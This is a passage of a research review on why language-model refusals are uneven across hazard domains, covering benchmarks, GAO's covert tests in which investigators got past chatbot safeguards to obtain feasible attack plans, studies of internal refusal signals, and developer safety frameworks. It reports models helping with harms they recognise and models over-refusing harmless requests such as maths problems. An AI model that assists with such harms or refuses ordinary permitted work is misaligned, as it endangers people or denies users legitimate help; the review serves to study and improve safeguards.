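For each situation, the model wrote questions that a well-meaning person might ask an assistant. None of the questions mentioned environmental harm, so the tested model had to infer it. After an automatic check and a human review, 1,068 questions remained. Luo and colleagues point out that a pollutant has much the same effect wherever someone releases it, so the use of Chinese law matters less than it might seem.

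The researchers put the questions to five models and graded each answer on whether it adopted the harmful behaviour, offered a safe alternative, gave any environmental or legal warning, and matched that warning to the risk. An answer counted as a success if it offered a safe alternative without the harmful behaviour, or if it included the harmful behaviour but warned specifically about its effects. The worst outcome was a plan that included the harmful behaviour with no warning.

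The researchers ran every question twice, once normally and once with a request for a short answer. They then repeated the short-answer version with a standing instruction to consider environmental and legal consequences and remind users of them. The table gives the results for questions in English.

| Model | Success, full answers | Success, short answers | Success, short answers with safety instruction | No warning, full answers | No warning, short answers |
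|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85% | 71% | 86% | 5% | 15% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 69% | 37% | 53% | 17% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68% | 33% | 65% | 17% | 48% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 67% | 38% | 66% | 17% | 43% |
| Qwen3-Max | 58% | 30% | 70% | 24% | 48% |

Asking for a short answer roughly halved the success rate of every model except GPT-5. Most of the change came from answers leaving out warnings. Averaged across the five models, the share of answers that adopted the harmful behaviour rose only from 61% to 68%, while the share that did so without a warning rose from 16% to 39%. Results in Chinese were broadly similar, though asking for short answers usually made less difference.

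The definition of success is fairly generous because it includes answers that contain the harmful behaviour along with a specific warning. About 41% of GPT-5's successful full answers were of this kind. If only safe alternatives count, GPT-5's success rate falls from 85% to 50%, and the other models' rates fall to between 29% and 37%. A warning gives a well-meaning user a reason to change plans, but someone in a hurry may follow the plan anyway.

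GPT-5 also graded all the answers, including its own. People agreed with its grades in 94% of a sample of 200, which suggests that the grades are sound overall. But this check doesn't rule out a modest bias by GPT-5 towards its own answers, so its lead over the other models may be somewhat smaller than it appears.

The safety instruction raised the success rate on short answers by between 15 and 40 percentage points. It also cut the share of harmful plans without a warning to 13% for Doubao and 7% or less for the others. Luo and colleagues conclude that the models could recognise the risks but often didn't consider them unless prompted. The large effect supports this conclusion, because the instruction didn't specify which risks to look for. Even so, about half of the answers adopted the harmful behaviour.

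The test can't measure how many unnecessary warnings the instruction would produce in ordinary use. Every question led towards some environmental harm, so a model that attached a detailed warning to every plan would have scored well. Including harmless questions would have revealed these unnecessary warnings, just as harmless requests reveal over-refusal.

Luo and colleagues also tested the five models on requests that stated the harmful behaviour directly. The models gave a specific warning in 83% to 90% of their full answers. GPT-5 did about as well as it had when the harm was implicit, and the other four improved considerably. The comparison is approximate because the earlier figures also count safe alternatives, while these count only specific warnings.

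Models or their filters rejected only 1% to 9% of these direct requests, so the usual response to an openly harmful environmental request was a warning. Many of the behaviours are minor offences, for which a warning may be enough. But the study doesn't report how many warnings came with the harmful help, so models may have warned the user and still complied in some cases.

A separate part of the study covered 227 protected animals and 58 protected plants. The researchers asked models 26 everyday questions about them, such as whether there was a market to buy one or how to care for it, and gave either the species' name or only a photograph. With only a photograph, models warned less often and identified at most about 40% of the animals. Even when they identified the species correctly, they rarely added a conservation warning.

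Warnings depended more on the activity than on the species. Responses often mentioned the law or conservation when a question was about hunting or buying, but rarely when it was about feeding an animal or watering a plant. Luo and colleagues describe the feeding and watering questions as blind spots. Some of these omissions seem reasonable, since a person may legally keep a protected plant and only want to know how much water it needs.

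### Covert tests of attack planning

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, tested chatbots on infrastructure attacks more directly. In spring 2026, its investigators posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies. Only one of their two scenarios was infrastructure sabotage, an attack on the electrical grid designed to cause economic harm. The other was an attack with an improvised explosive device designed to cause mass casualties.

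According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), the investigators randomly assigned two platforms to the explosives scenario and two to the grid scenario, and tested each platform once. GAO released its findings in November without disclosing the prompts or which platform produced which result.

Every platform's safeguards denied requests, removed information or suspended accounts. But the investigators got past them each time, and GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that all four platforms eventually provided feasible information for planning and carrying out an attack. This took less than 12 hours on each platform. GAO checked the results through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. ABC News reports that these experts included the commander of a fire department's bomb squad.

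GAO is concerned that the platforms assembled existing information into viable plans within hours, when the work would otherwise have taken weeks or months. As with the biological answers, a model may provide uplift by quickly finding and combining public facts.

However, the tests don't show how much time the platforms saved, because none was run without an AI platform for comparison. GAO notes that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. The expert checks support the claim that the plans were feasible, but not that an untrained person could have carried them out. In the laboratory trial with novices, access to models led to little measurable improvement in the final results, and building a device, like laboratory work, takes practical skill. Physical attacks on a grid may depend less on such skill, so the comparison is only approximate.

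FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that GAO discussed more than 300 of its prompts with one company, which disputed the impression that its safeguards had failed. The company's representatives said that a third of the prompts had received benign answers, a third had been refused and a third had led to something less harmful. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's information technology audits, replied that the safeguards hadn't worked, because the investigators still got the information they wanted.

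Both accounts can be accurate, because the company counted individual answers while GAO looked at what a persistent user had obtained by the end. The refusal rate for those 300 prompts would have been about a third, or two-thirds counting redirections, and neither figure would have shown that the investigators ended up with a feasible plan. The terrorism pilot's refusal rate of about 80% for explosives has a similar limit, because its testers stopped after a refusal. In the GAO tests, two platforms gave feasible information about explosives to investigators who kept trying.

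All four companies told GAO that they had improved their products since the tests. FedScoop reports that Anthropic also objected to comparing the models. Anthropic was right, because four tests can't rank platforms or hazard domains. Each platform was tested once, on one scenario, so it may have failed through bad luck or because its scenario was harder to guard. Even if the results had differed, it would have been hard to tell whether the platform or the subject was responsible.

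Four tests can establish little about rates. If every test had the same chance of producing a feasible plan, four successes out of four would be compatible with any chance from about 40% to 100%, using a 95% interval. For the two grid tests or the two explosives tests alone, the interval would run from about 16% to 100%. The results therefore can't show whether platforms guard against grid attacks better or worse than they guard against bombs.

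GAO's findings show that safeguards on four of the most widely used platforms could fail against a persistent user in spring 2026. GAO found a failure on every platform it tried, and a single failure is enough to prove that a safeguard can be defeated. It is unknown whether the companies' later changes would stop the same investigators.

### Deliberate damage to ecosystems and farming

None of these tests gives a compliance rate for requests to deliberately damage crops, livestock or wild habitats. Bugaud tested environmental crime, Luo and colleagues mainly tested well-meaning questions, and GAO tested attacks on people and the grid. The SciHazard benchmark doesn't provide one either, because it has no separate results for agriculture or environmental science, and hazardous questions in those disciplines may not involve sabotage.

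Press reports give only a few examples of how models respond to questions about such sabotage, too few to show how often any model would respond the same way. The Star reported that Google's Gemini had answered a question about harm to the livestock industry. Google replied that the answer came from an earlier model and contained publicly available information that wasn't harmful. According to the same article, one version of Anthropic's Claude refused questions about a threat to crops, but an older version answered in detail. Anthropic said that its older models were less likely to provide harmful information.

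Estimating the missing rate from neighbouring domains would be risky. A model's biological safeguards might catch a request to attack farming with a disease, but developers may have designed those safeguards mainly around threats to people. Bugaud's result for environmental crime is also a poor guide, because compliance varied so much within that domain.

The lack of published failures does not show that models handle these requests well. Developers and governments may have tested models privately, and researchers have good reason not to publish details that could help an attacker. Researchers could still publish rates without the prompts, as Bugaud did for other domains. A useful test would also include legitimate questions from farmers, vets and conservation workers, who need to know what threatens animals, crops and habitats in order to protect them.

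## Why does refusal training fail to spread evenly?

Developers can write safety examples for only a small part of the harm that people might ask about, so a model has to apply what it learns to requests that no example covered, and it does this unevenly. The open-weight models that Bugaud tested helped far more often with surveillance than with trafficking. In *aiXamine* (2026), which scores many models on finer categories, the average gap between a model's best and worst safety alignment categories was 16.8 points.

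Four explanations are plausible. Safety training may include too few examples from some domains, or training to be helpful may outweigh training to refuse. Models may also respond more to words associated with crime than to the consequences of answering, or refuse most reliably where criminal law is clear. All four explanations can be true at once, and the same result often fits several.

### Knowledge spreads further than refusal

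Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, observed that pretraining gives a model many abilities that safety training never covers, so the model may use them without having learned when to decline. They called this mismatched generalisation. They wanted to explain why attacks on the safeguards of early models such as GPT-4 succeeded. They didn't compare hazard domains, so applying the idea to environmental crime or surveillance goes beyond their evidence.

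If the idea is right, models should refuse least in the domains with the fewest safety examples, and new examples should help most in their own domain. Wei and colleagues also warned that the mismatch could worsen as models get larger unless developers extend safety training to keep up. The uneven effect of model size in SoSBench is consistent with this warning but could have other causes.

Safety datasets that outsiders can inspect have large gaps. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) found that earlier datasets for testing refusal had many examples of some harms and few of others, such as self-harm and animal-related crimes. *StepSafe* (2026) added 512 unsafe examples to a training set for AI agents, concentrating on violations that were rare in the original set, yet environmental harm remained "essentially uncovered". *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) looked for six categories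 of harm in several languages. Material originally written in each language covered four categories in French, four in Swahili and two in Hausa. No dataset of any kind covered self-harm in Hausa.

These gaps make the explanation possible but don't prove it. Companies keep most of their safety data private, so outsiders can't compare the number of examples in each domain with that domain's refusal rate. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* provides indirect evidence. Refusal behaviour stays similar within a model family across sizes and generations, which suggests that it comes from the developer's post-training choices rather than the network's design. The audit also found that models protect some demographic groups less than others, and suggests that safety data contain too few examples of less visible abuse, such as language that targets disabled people.

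Comparing languages gives a cleaner test than comparing subjects, because a translated request keeps the same harm. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) found that safety training in languages with plenty of data didn't reliably carry over to other languages unless the training included examples in those languages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise warns that safety measures added after initial training may not generalise to all inputs.

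Refusal can also spread much further than the examples used to train it. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom? Boundary-Aware Self-Distillation*, trained Qwen3-8B to refuse manipulative political requests, using no harmful examples from other domains. Its refusal rate on such requests rose from 9% to 85%. Unsafe answers on three broad tests of harmfulness fell from 26% to 0.14%, so the training affected subjects far from politics. But the model also refused 74% of the safe prompts in a standard test of over-refusal, up from 2%.

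The model seems to have learned to refuse anything that looked risky, whereas a simple coverage account would have predicted little change outside politics. A shortage of examples in a new domain may therefore affect a model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones more than its tendency to refuse. The spread also depends on the model. *The Missing Half* (2026) found that refusal training greatly reduced a different class of risky behaviour in two Qwen models but barely affected a Llama model.

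### When a harmful request looks like ordinary work

Wei and colleagues also proposed that a model's objectives compete. Developers train it to predict text, follow instructions and stay safe, and these aims conflict on some requests. An openly malicious request resembles few examples of good help, so training the model to be helpful does little to make it answer. A harmful request that resembles ordinary professional work is much closer to what the model has learned to help with.

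Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, express the balance as a formula for the quantity that training reduces:

*total loss = α × loss on harmful requests + (1 − α) × loss on harmless requests*

The loss measures how far the model's answers are from the desired ones, which are refusals for harmful requests and help for harmless ones. The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value favours refusal. A model that can't distinguish the two kinds of request can improve on one only by getting worse on the other.

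Training a model to refuse harmful requests can also make it refuse many harmless ones. Xue and colleagues taught refusal to a Llama 3 model that had lost its earlier safety training. The share of requests it answered in one harmful set fell from 86% to 1%, but it also refused 96% of school-level maths problems, having refused none before, even though the training included about 22,000 ordinary harmless examples. A Qwen model with the same training refused 30% of the maths problems, so the effect varies between models.

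Leading models have a milder form of the same problem. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) cites a test of 32 models in which the safer ones also tended to refuse more harmless requests, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would mean identical rankings).

If competing objectives explain the gaps between domains, models should refuse least when harmful requests resemble legitimate ones. Some results fit this prediction. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, models failed to comply with 95% of requests about violent crimes and 92% of those about sex-related crimes, but only 47% of requests for specialised advice, which many people need for legitimate reasons. Models in the terrorism pilot also complied more often when a request stated a benign purpose.

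*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) put harmless but alarming requests to four small models, with and without a preface that invoked a supreme court. The preface raised refusals in three of the models, even though an official setting should make a request look more legitimate. In French, it raised Llama 3.1's average refusal rate across five topics from 17% to 46%. The fourth model, Qwen 3, almost never refused with or without the preface.

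Pattison and colleagues tested sympathetic requests more directly by having a language model write 1,290 requests for help in breaking a rule. Most gave a good reason, such as that the rule was unjust or that the authority had no right to impose it. Across 18 model configurations, models declined 75% of the requests that gave a good reason, and 60% of those where helping required no dangerous knowledge. The reasons had some influence, because models helped with only 4% of requests to break fair rules. But a good reason usually wasn't enough, so whether a model helps can't depend only on how legitimate the request appears.

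### The vocabulary of crime

A model that associates refusal with particular words will refuse harmless requests that contain them and may miss harmful requests that don't. Xue and colleagues show how safety training could create this association. When a model learns to refuse a harmful request, it learns to associate refusal with the whole text, including harmless parts such as a polite opening or a mention of making a video.

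To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful content from training requests and keep everything else. The Llama 3 model refused 4% of these harmless versions before safety training and 71% afterwards, or 100% if the training gave harmless examples no weight. The refusal rate fell as the researchers rewrote the harmless versions to be less like the original requests.

Standard refusal phrases may also contribute. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) divides safety answers into a refusal statement and the reason for it, and finds that formulaic statements make models more sensitive to superficial cues.

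In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) took 130 prompts that eight models had all answered and added one harm-related word unrelated to the request. Every model's refusal rate rose, by between 10 and 49 percentage points. In a larger set of 321 prompts, Qwen3.5-4B could reliably name the unrelated word in a separate chat for 267, but its refusal rate on those 267 still rose by 33 points.

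The model may have misunderstood the request rather than reacted to the word alone. In a related test on harmless requests, 98.6% of the refusals treated the added word as part of what the user wanted.

The same researchers ranked 71,583 words by how far each shifted Qwen3.5-4B's internal state towards refusal. Sexual terms and slurs ranked above words for weapons and hacking. If vocabulary drives refusals, models should refuse sexual requests more than most others. Consistent with this, *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) found that the share of requests answered was lowest for sexual content (37%) and highest for fraud (69%). However, the requests in these categories may not have been equally serious.

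*Read the Scene, Not the Script* (Wu, Quan and colleagues, 2025) varies the wording of requests separately from their outcomes. Its benchmark has 150 groups of four requests, one for each combination of alarming or neutral wording with a harmful or harmless outcome. A model that relied only on wording would fail on every harmful request with neutral wording and every harmless request with alarming wording.

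None of the 12 open-weight models came close to that. Six had error rates of 17% to 22% on the harmful requests in neutral language and 38% to 65% on the harmless requests in alarming language. The other six had error rates of 57% to 84% on the harmful requests and 5% to 27% on the harmless ones.

Wu and colleagues conclude that models rely too heavily on wording and neglect consequences. Their results better support the weaker claim that wording matters, because no model failed often on both kinds of request. The models differed mainly in how cautious they were overall, a pattern that a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness would also produce. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) made a similar comparison in one small Qwen model and found that refusal depended far more on actual harm than on alarming words.

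### Harms with clear criminal law

Criminal law could affect which requests a model refuses. Court reports, newspapers and textbooks describe established crimes as crimes, so a model's pretraining text presents them that way. Established crimes are also easy for developers and raters to identify and write into policies. A harm that many people condemn but no statute forbids may be less clearly presented as wrong in the pretraining text, and harder to identify and write into policies.

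Bugaud's seven domains fit this idea. Trafficking, corruption, environmental crime and election interference all have dedicated criminal statutes and enforcement agencies in the United States, and they had the four lowest compliance rates. Labour exploitation, which criminal law partly covers, came next. Scientific fraud and surveillance, for which Bugaud lists no criminal penalties, had the highest rates. A random ordering of the seven rates would have a 1 in 105 chance of producing this grouping.

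Coincidence is therefore unlikely, but any other factor that divides the domains the same way would fit equally well. Bugaud names five possible mechanisms: trigger words, how often a harm appears in training data, legal status, the way a request frames the task, and the role the user claims. Seven domains are too few to separate them, because a statistical model with a term for each mechanism and an overall average would have only one data point left over. Most requests in the low-compliance domains also named the harm in plain criminal terms, so legal status and vocabulary varied together.

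It is also unclear how far Bugaud expected the pattern. Bugaud calls the link with legal status post hoc, meaning that it was noticed after seeing the results, but also reports choosing the domains before collecting data, partly so that they would differ in legal status. These statements can both be true if the choice was deliberate and the analysis came later. This matters because a predicted pattern is stronger evidence than one of many that a researcher could have noticed afterwards. Bugaud also wanted the domains to vary in how prominent they are in training data, but estimated this informally and does not rate individual domains.

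Some differences within domains support the legal explanation, although each figure comes from only a few scenarios. Models never helped with the exploitation of migrants, which trafficking law covers, but usually helped with monitoring workers. Within scientific fraud, they complied least often with requests for grant fraud (36.7%), which prosecutors can pursue, and most often with requests for citation fraud (86.7%).

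Some differences count against the idea that models refuse requests according to how clearly illegal they are. Models helped with money laundering but not with obstruction, although both are plainly criminal. Among election-related requests, they complied least often with those for opposition research (3.3%), although campaigns do much of it lawfully.

Bugaud argues that the gap within labour exploitation counts against both the vocabulary and legal explanations, because the requests share the same terms and legal background. This seems mistaken, since the gap fits both explanations quite well. It is between exploiting migrants and monitoring workers, which people describe in different words. Bugaud also notes elsewhere that federal trafficking law applies to exploiting migrants, while monitoring workers is unregulated.

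Results from other studies are also mixed. In the court-preface study, Llama 3.1 refused 35% of French requests without a preface on illegal topics and 15% on unethical ones. An earlier version of the study, *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (2026), also reports that illegal topics drew the most refusals overall.

*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found refusal rates above 80% in seven of 11 categories of harm. The other four were malware, political campaigning, privacy violations and tailored financial advice. The legal explanation fits campaigning and financial advice, much of which is lawful, but it doesn't fit malware, because spreading it is a crime. It also doesn't fit adult content, which is often lawful but was among the seven categories that models refused most. Fraud is also a crime, but models answered it more often than any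 other category in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*.

The results of Pattison and colleagues suggest a broader version of the explanation, in which models may react to any request that openly involves breaking a rule. Models mostly declined to help people break rules set by landlords and housing associations as well as by governments, so criminal law can't be all that matters. This would help explain why models seldom refuse requests about surveillance, which may break no rule, but not why the older models in Bugaud's study so often helped users evade environmental regulators.

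### Do different harms share one signal inside a model?

Researchers can also look for causes inside a model. A model represents a request as long lists of numbers, and a consistent difference between the lists for harmful and harmless requests can act as a harm signal. If every kind of harm produced the same signal, a model that had learned to refuse one kind could in principle refuse them all. Separate signals would make it easier for refusal to cover some kinds and miss others.

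*Death by a Thousand Directions* (Shah, Angeline and colleagues, 2025) trained a detector for each of 55 kinds of harm in Llama 3.1. In all but one of the model's layers, a single component accounted for at least 95% of the variation among the detectors, which suggests a largely shared signal. But each detector was trained by comparing only ten harmful prompts with ordinary instructions from another dataset, so some of the shared component may reflect differences between the two datasets.

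Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, avoided this problem by using matched pairs of requests that shared a topic and sentence form but differed in harmful intent. They built 100 pairs for each of 11 categories of harm and another 100 that mixed the categories, then ran them through versions of Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The average difference between harmful and harmless requests gave one signal for each category and one general signal. The researchers then subtracted the general signal from each category's signal:

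*r = v − (v · g) g*

Here *v* is the category's signal, *g* is the general signal scaled to length 1, and *v · g* measures how much of *v* lies along *g*. The remainder, *r*, is specific to the category.

Park and colleagues added each remainder to the models' processing of harmless instructions. In one test they asked the model whether the instruction could cause harm, and in another they checked whether the model refused it.

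They found that harms share a general signal and that some also have a signal of their own. In all three models, the category-specific remainders for hate and violence and for adult content had the largest effect in making harmless instructions seem harmful. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violations had smaller effects, and the other five had little or none. A model with a weak remainder for fraud, for example, may still recognise fraud from the general signal.

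The models' judgements of harm were largely similar, but their refusals were less so. Rank correlations between pairs of models were 0.89 to 0.97 for judgements of harm and 0.59 to 0.80 for refusals. The adult-content remainder caused the most refusals in Gemma and Qwen but ranked fifth in Llama.

The effects on judgement and refusal also differed within a single model. In Qwen, the remainder for hate and violence raised judgements of harm by 60.6 percentage points but caused refusals 1.0% of the time, while the remainder for illegal activity raised judgements of harm by 5.1 points but caused refusals 7.1% of the time.

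This pattern would make sense if models learn what is harmful from similar pretraining text and learn what to refuse from each developer's own safety training. It is therefore modest evidence for the coverage explanation, although the study didn't examine training data. It is less informative about why refusal fails, because Park and colleagues took their signals only from pairs in which the model refused the harmful request and answered the harmless one.

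### How a model can identify a harm and still assist

In Bugaud's tests, models could often explain what was wrong with a project they had agreed to help with. This can happen because ordinary safety training doesn't guarantee that a model will apply its moral judgement before it answers.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) traced judgement and refusal through the training of OLMo-3, an open model whose developer publishes versions from many stages. The model's internal representation of moral content formed during pretraining. Its similarity to the final pretrained version rose from 0.869 early on to 0.999, where 1 means the two point in the same direction. Later training shifted this representation once but didn't rebuild it. The signal that controls refusal was largely new, with a similarity of 0.155 to its nearest equivalent in the pretrained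 model.

Reblitz-Richardson then swapped parts of the moral representation between 42 pairs of matched requests and measured how the model's judgement and refusal signal changed. As the swapped part grew, the effect on judgement reached 66% of a full swap's effect, while the effect on refusal levelled off at about 24%. Refusal in OLMo-3 apparently depends on a narrow signal of harm and makes little use of the model's broader moral understanding. Such a model could explain why a surveillance system was wrong and still help design it if the request produced too weak a harm signal.

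The swapping result is inconclusive. The confidence interval for the difference between judgement and refusal included zero, and OLMo-3 refused only about 17% of the most severe requests in one test, so there was little refusal to study. Llama 3.1's refusals depended on moral content about as broadly as its judgements did, so models differ in how much they separate the two.

*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) found a similar gap in medical safety. A simple classifier using the internal state of Qwen 2.5 scored 98.2% at separating hazardous from harmless clinical cases, where chance is 50%. The model's own answers identified only 45.1% of the hazards. The paper calls this a 53-point gap, although the two percentages measure different things and shouldn't be subtracted. Still, the model's internal state clearly contained information that was missing from its answers.

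Some models may not make the judgement unless asked. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate websites on a user's behalf, in tasks where a fact about a person made the requested action harmful. Without reasoning beforehand, agents did not mention that fact in 98.8% of harmful runs. With reasoning, they connected the fact to the action but still went ahead. Either failure could explain Bugaud's results.

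The same disconnect can also make models refuse too much. In *Blind Refusal*, an automatic grader judged that 56.5% of models' refusals to help someone break an unjust or illegitimate rule discussed why the rule might not deserve obedience. Human reviewers thought the grader was too quick to find such discussion, so the true share is probably lower.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

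Existing tests compare hazard domains as they are, so vocabulary, legal status, severity and the number of safety examples all vary together. Bugaud proposes a separate test for each mechanism, such as changing the vocabulary of requests or repeating the study under other countries' laws. A stronger experiment would vary these factors independently. Researchers would have to control the training as well as the requests, because they can't learn how many safety examples a model has seen by changing a request.

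Researchers could start with an open-weight model that has had no safety training and choose about 20 hazard domains that specialists rate as equally severe, half of them covered by clear criminal law and half not. They would train many copies of the model, randomly choosing which domains to include in each copy's safety examples. For some copies, they would also give refusals more weight by using a higher α. The test requests would follow the design of Wu and colleagues, with harmful and harmless versions of each task in both alarming and neutral language.

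| Explanation | What researchers vary | Result it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Too few safety examples | Whether a domain has examples in training | Models distinguish harmful from harmless requests better in domains with examples |
| Competing objectives | Weight on refusal in training | Refusals of harmful and harmless requests rise together |
| Vocabulary | Alarming or neutral language, with the same outcome | Refusal depends on the language |
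| Legal status | Clear or unclear criminal law, with equal examples and similar language | Models refuse more where the law is clear |

The most important part of the experiment is assigning safety examples to domains at random, because this breaks the link between a domain's legal status and the number of examples it has. If models refused reliably in domains with clear criminal law even without examples, coverage would be a poor explanation for uneven refusal. If they refused reliably wherever they had examples, regardless of the law, legal status would matter mainly because it influences which examples developers write.

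The experiment couldn't equalise pretraining data, where established crimes may appear more often. Researchers could partly account for this by using a model with published pretraining data and counting how often each harm appears. They would also need to repeat the experiment in several model families, since refusal training has spread very differently in Qwen and Llama.

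## Why do developers guard some domains more heavily than others?

Developers can't fully control how refusal training spreads across domains, but they can choose which domains get extra protection, such as a dedicated classifier, tests by specialists or limits on who may use a model. The largest developers explain these choices in published safety frameworks, which list the abilities each company considers most dangerous and the safeguards it plans for models that have them.

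### How a domain gets onto the list

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: those useful for biological and chemical weapons, those useful for cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, which means speeding up AI research itself. OpenAI tracks an ability only if its risk meets five criteria. The ability must have a plausible route to harm, and it must be measurable. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The harm must also be "net new", meaning that people couldn't already cause it on that scale, or as cheaply, with older tools. Finally, it must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

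These criteria leave out most of the harms in Bugaud's comparison of seven domains. Workplace surveillance can hurt many people, but the damage builds up gradually, and employers were doing it long before language models existed. None of the criteria concerns how readily models help, so the high compliance rate Bugaud found for surveillance wouldn't put it on the list.

OpenAI also used to track persuasion but stopped in April 2025, although its recent models had reached "medium" risk in that area, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI decided that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm. It now handles the risk by prohibiting the use of its products for political campaigning or lobbying and by investigating influence operations.

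OpenAI had a different reason for moving nuclear and radiological weapons to a list for further research. Building a nuclear weapon takes classified knowledge and materials that are very hard to get, and OpenAI can't fully study the risk outside a classified setting. It still trains its models to refuse high-risk requests about such weapons, so a domain can have some protection without being on the main list.

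Each tracked domain has two thresholds. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches "High" if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats. It reaches "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process itself when connected to the right equipment. A High model must have strong safeguards before release, and a Critical model must also have them during development. OpenAI uses biological tests as the indicator for both biology and chemistry because biological threats could be more severe. These tests would miss a model whose chemical ability exceeded its biological ability.

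OpenAI will treat a model as having crossed a risk threshold before it has proof. When it released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks online, it treated the model as High in biology and chemistry without definitive evidence. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) announced that the company couldn't rule out Critical cyber ability in its model Astra. By September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so. This precaution doesn't extend to harms outside the tracked domains, because OpenAI has set no thresholds for them.

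OpenAI applied a framework from April 2025 to Astra. The company plans to revise the framework, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes changes to how it monitors and secures its models and lists no new kinds of misuse to track.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 has four thresholds, two of which concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known weapons with catastrophic potential. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the scarce specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon, with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. The other two cover AI systems that could sabotage important work and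 those that could automate research.

Anthropic leaves other harms to its Usage Policy, which customers must follow, and to its research on how AI affects society. None of the four thresholds covers cyberattacks, but Anthropic still puts strong cybersecurity safeguards on its most capable public model, so a company's framework doesn't fully determine which domains it guards.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and models that might undermine human control. Google DeepMind gave manipulation its own threshold five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. Two companies with similar technology therefore reached opposite conclusions about whether the risk was severe and measurable enough to track.

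Developers still use refusal training and account monitoring for harms outside the frameworks, but they have not published a level of model ability at which they must add protection or delay a release because of those harms. The frameworks therefore explain the extra layers of protection better than they explain ordinary refusals. Trafficking had the lowest compliance rate in Bugaud's study, and models in the terrorism pilot refused about 80% of requests concerning explosives, yet none of these frameworks has a threshold for either.

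The extra layers may also depend on competitors. If another company releases a model with High capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own safeguards in that domain. It would have to judge that doing so doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other company. Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry and says it can't commit to following those recommendations if other companies don't.

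### What governments ask developers to examine

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI helps developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In May, OpenAI (2026) responded to the code and a Californian law on advanced AI with a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It covers the four risks the code singles out: cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model.

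This document sets a much lower threshold for severe harm than the *Preparedness Framework* does. It includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. The lower threshold doesn't add many domains, however. If a person planned an attack with conventional explosives with a model's help, the attack could kill more than 50 people without fitting any of the four categories. Counting only single incidents also excludes harm that accumulates. A million frauds costing $2,000 each would total $2 billion, but none would come close to the threshold.

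The table compares the domains in the two OpenAI documents and Anthropic's policy.

| Domain | OpenAI's own thresholds | Anthropic's thresholds | OpenAI's tiers for EU and Californian rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Under research | No | Named, still under research |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | No | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Yes | Yes | Part of loss of control |
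| Models that evade or sabotage human control | Under research | Yes | Yes, partly exploratory |
| Manipulation | No | No | Named, no settled tiers |
| Fraud, surveillance, environmental crime, conventional attacks | No | No | No |

Being on an official list of hazards can mean little in practice, as manipulation shows. OpenAI defines three tiers of ability for cyberattacks and three for CBRN weapons, with examples for each, but none for manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory". It argues that monitoring after release works better against influence operations than testing beforehand. This is reasonable for campaigns that spread over many accounts and conversations, but it means outsiders can't point to a level of ability that would require OpenAI to do more.

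The US government's testing agreements are narrower in scope. Its testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has voluntary agreements with companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to evaluate models before release. According to Tech Against Terrorism, the agreements cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Terrorism is included only where it involves one of these subjects. An executive order in June 2026 told agencies to set up a voluntary review before release and a classified process for measuring advanced cyber abilities.

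This overlap between governments and companies doesn't independently confirm that they picked the right domains. Company frameworks served as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the EU, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. Still, European officials didn't simply copy OpenAI's list, since their code adds manipulation.

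### Why a classifier protects only its own domain

Before building a classifier for a domain, a developer must decide what it should block. Specialists work out how someone might misuse a model and which information would help them but isn't part of ordinary science. The developer then trains a separate model on examples of forbidden and permitted text. Anthropic calls its versions constitutional classifiers because it uses written rules, or a "constitution", to produce the examples.

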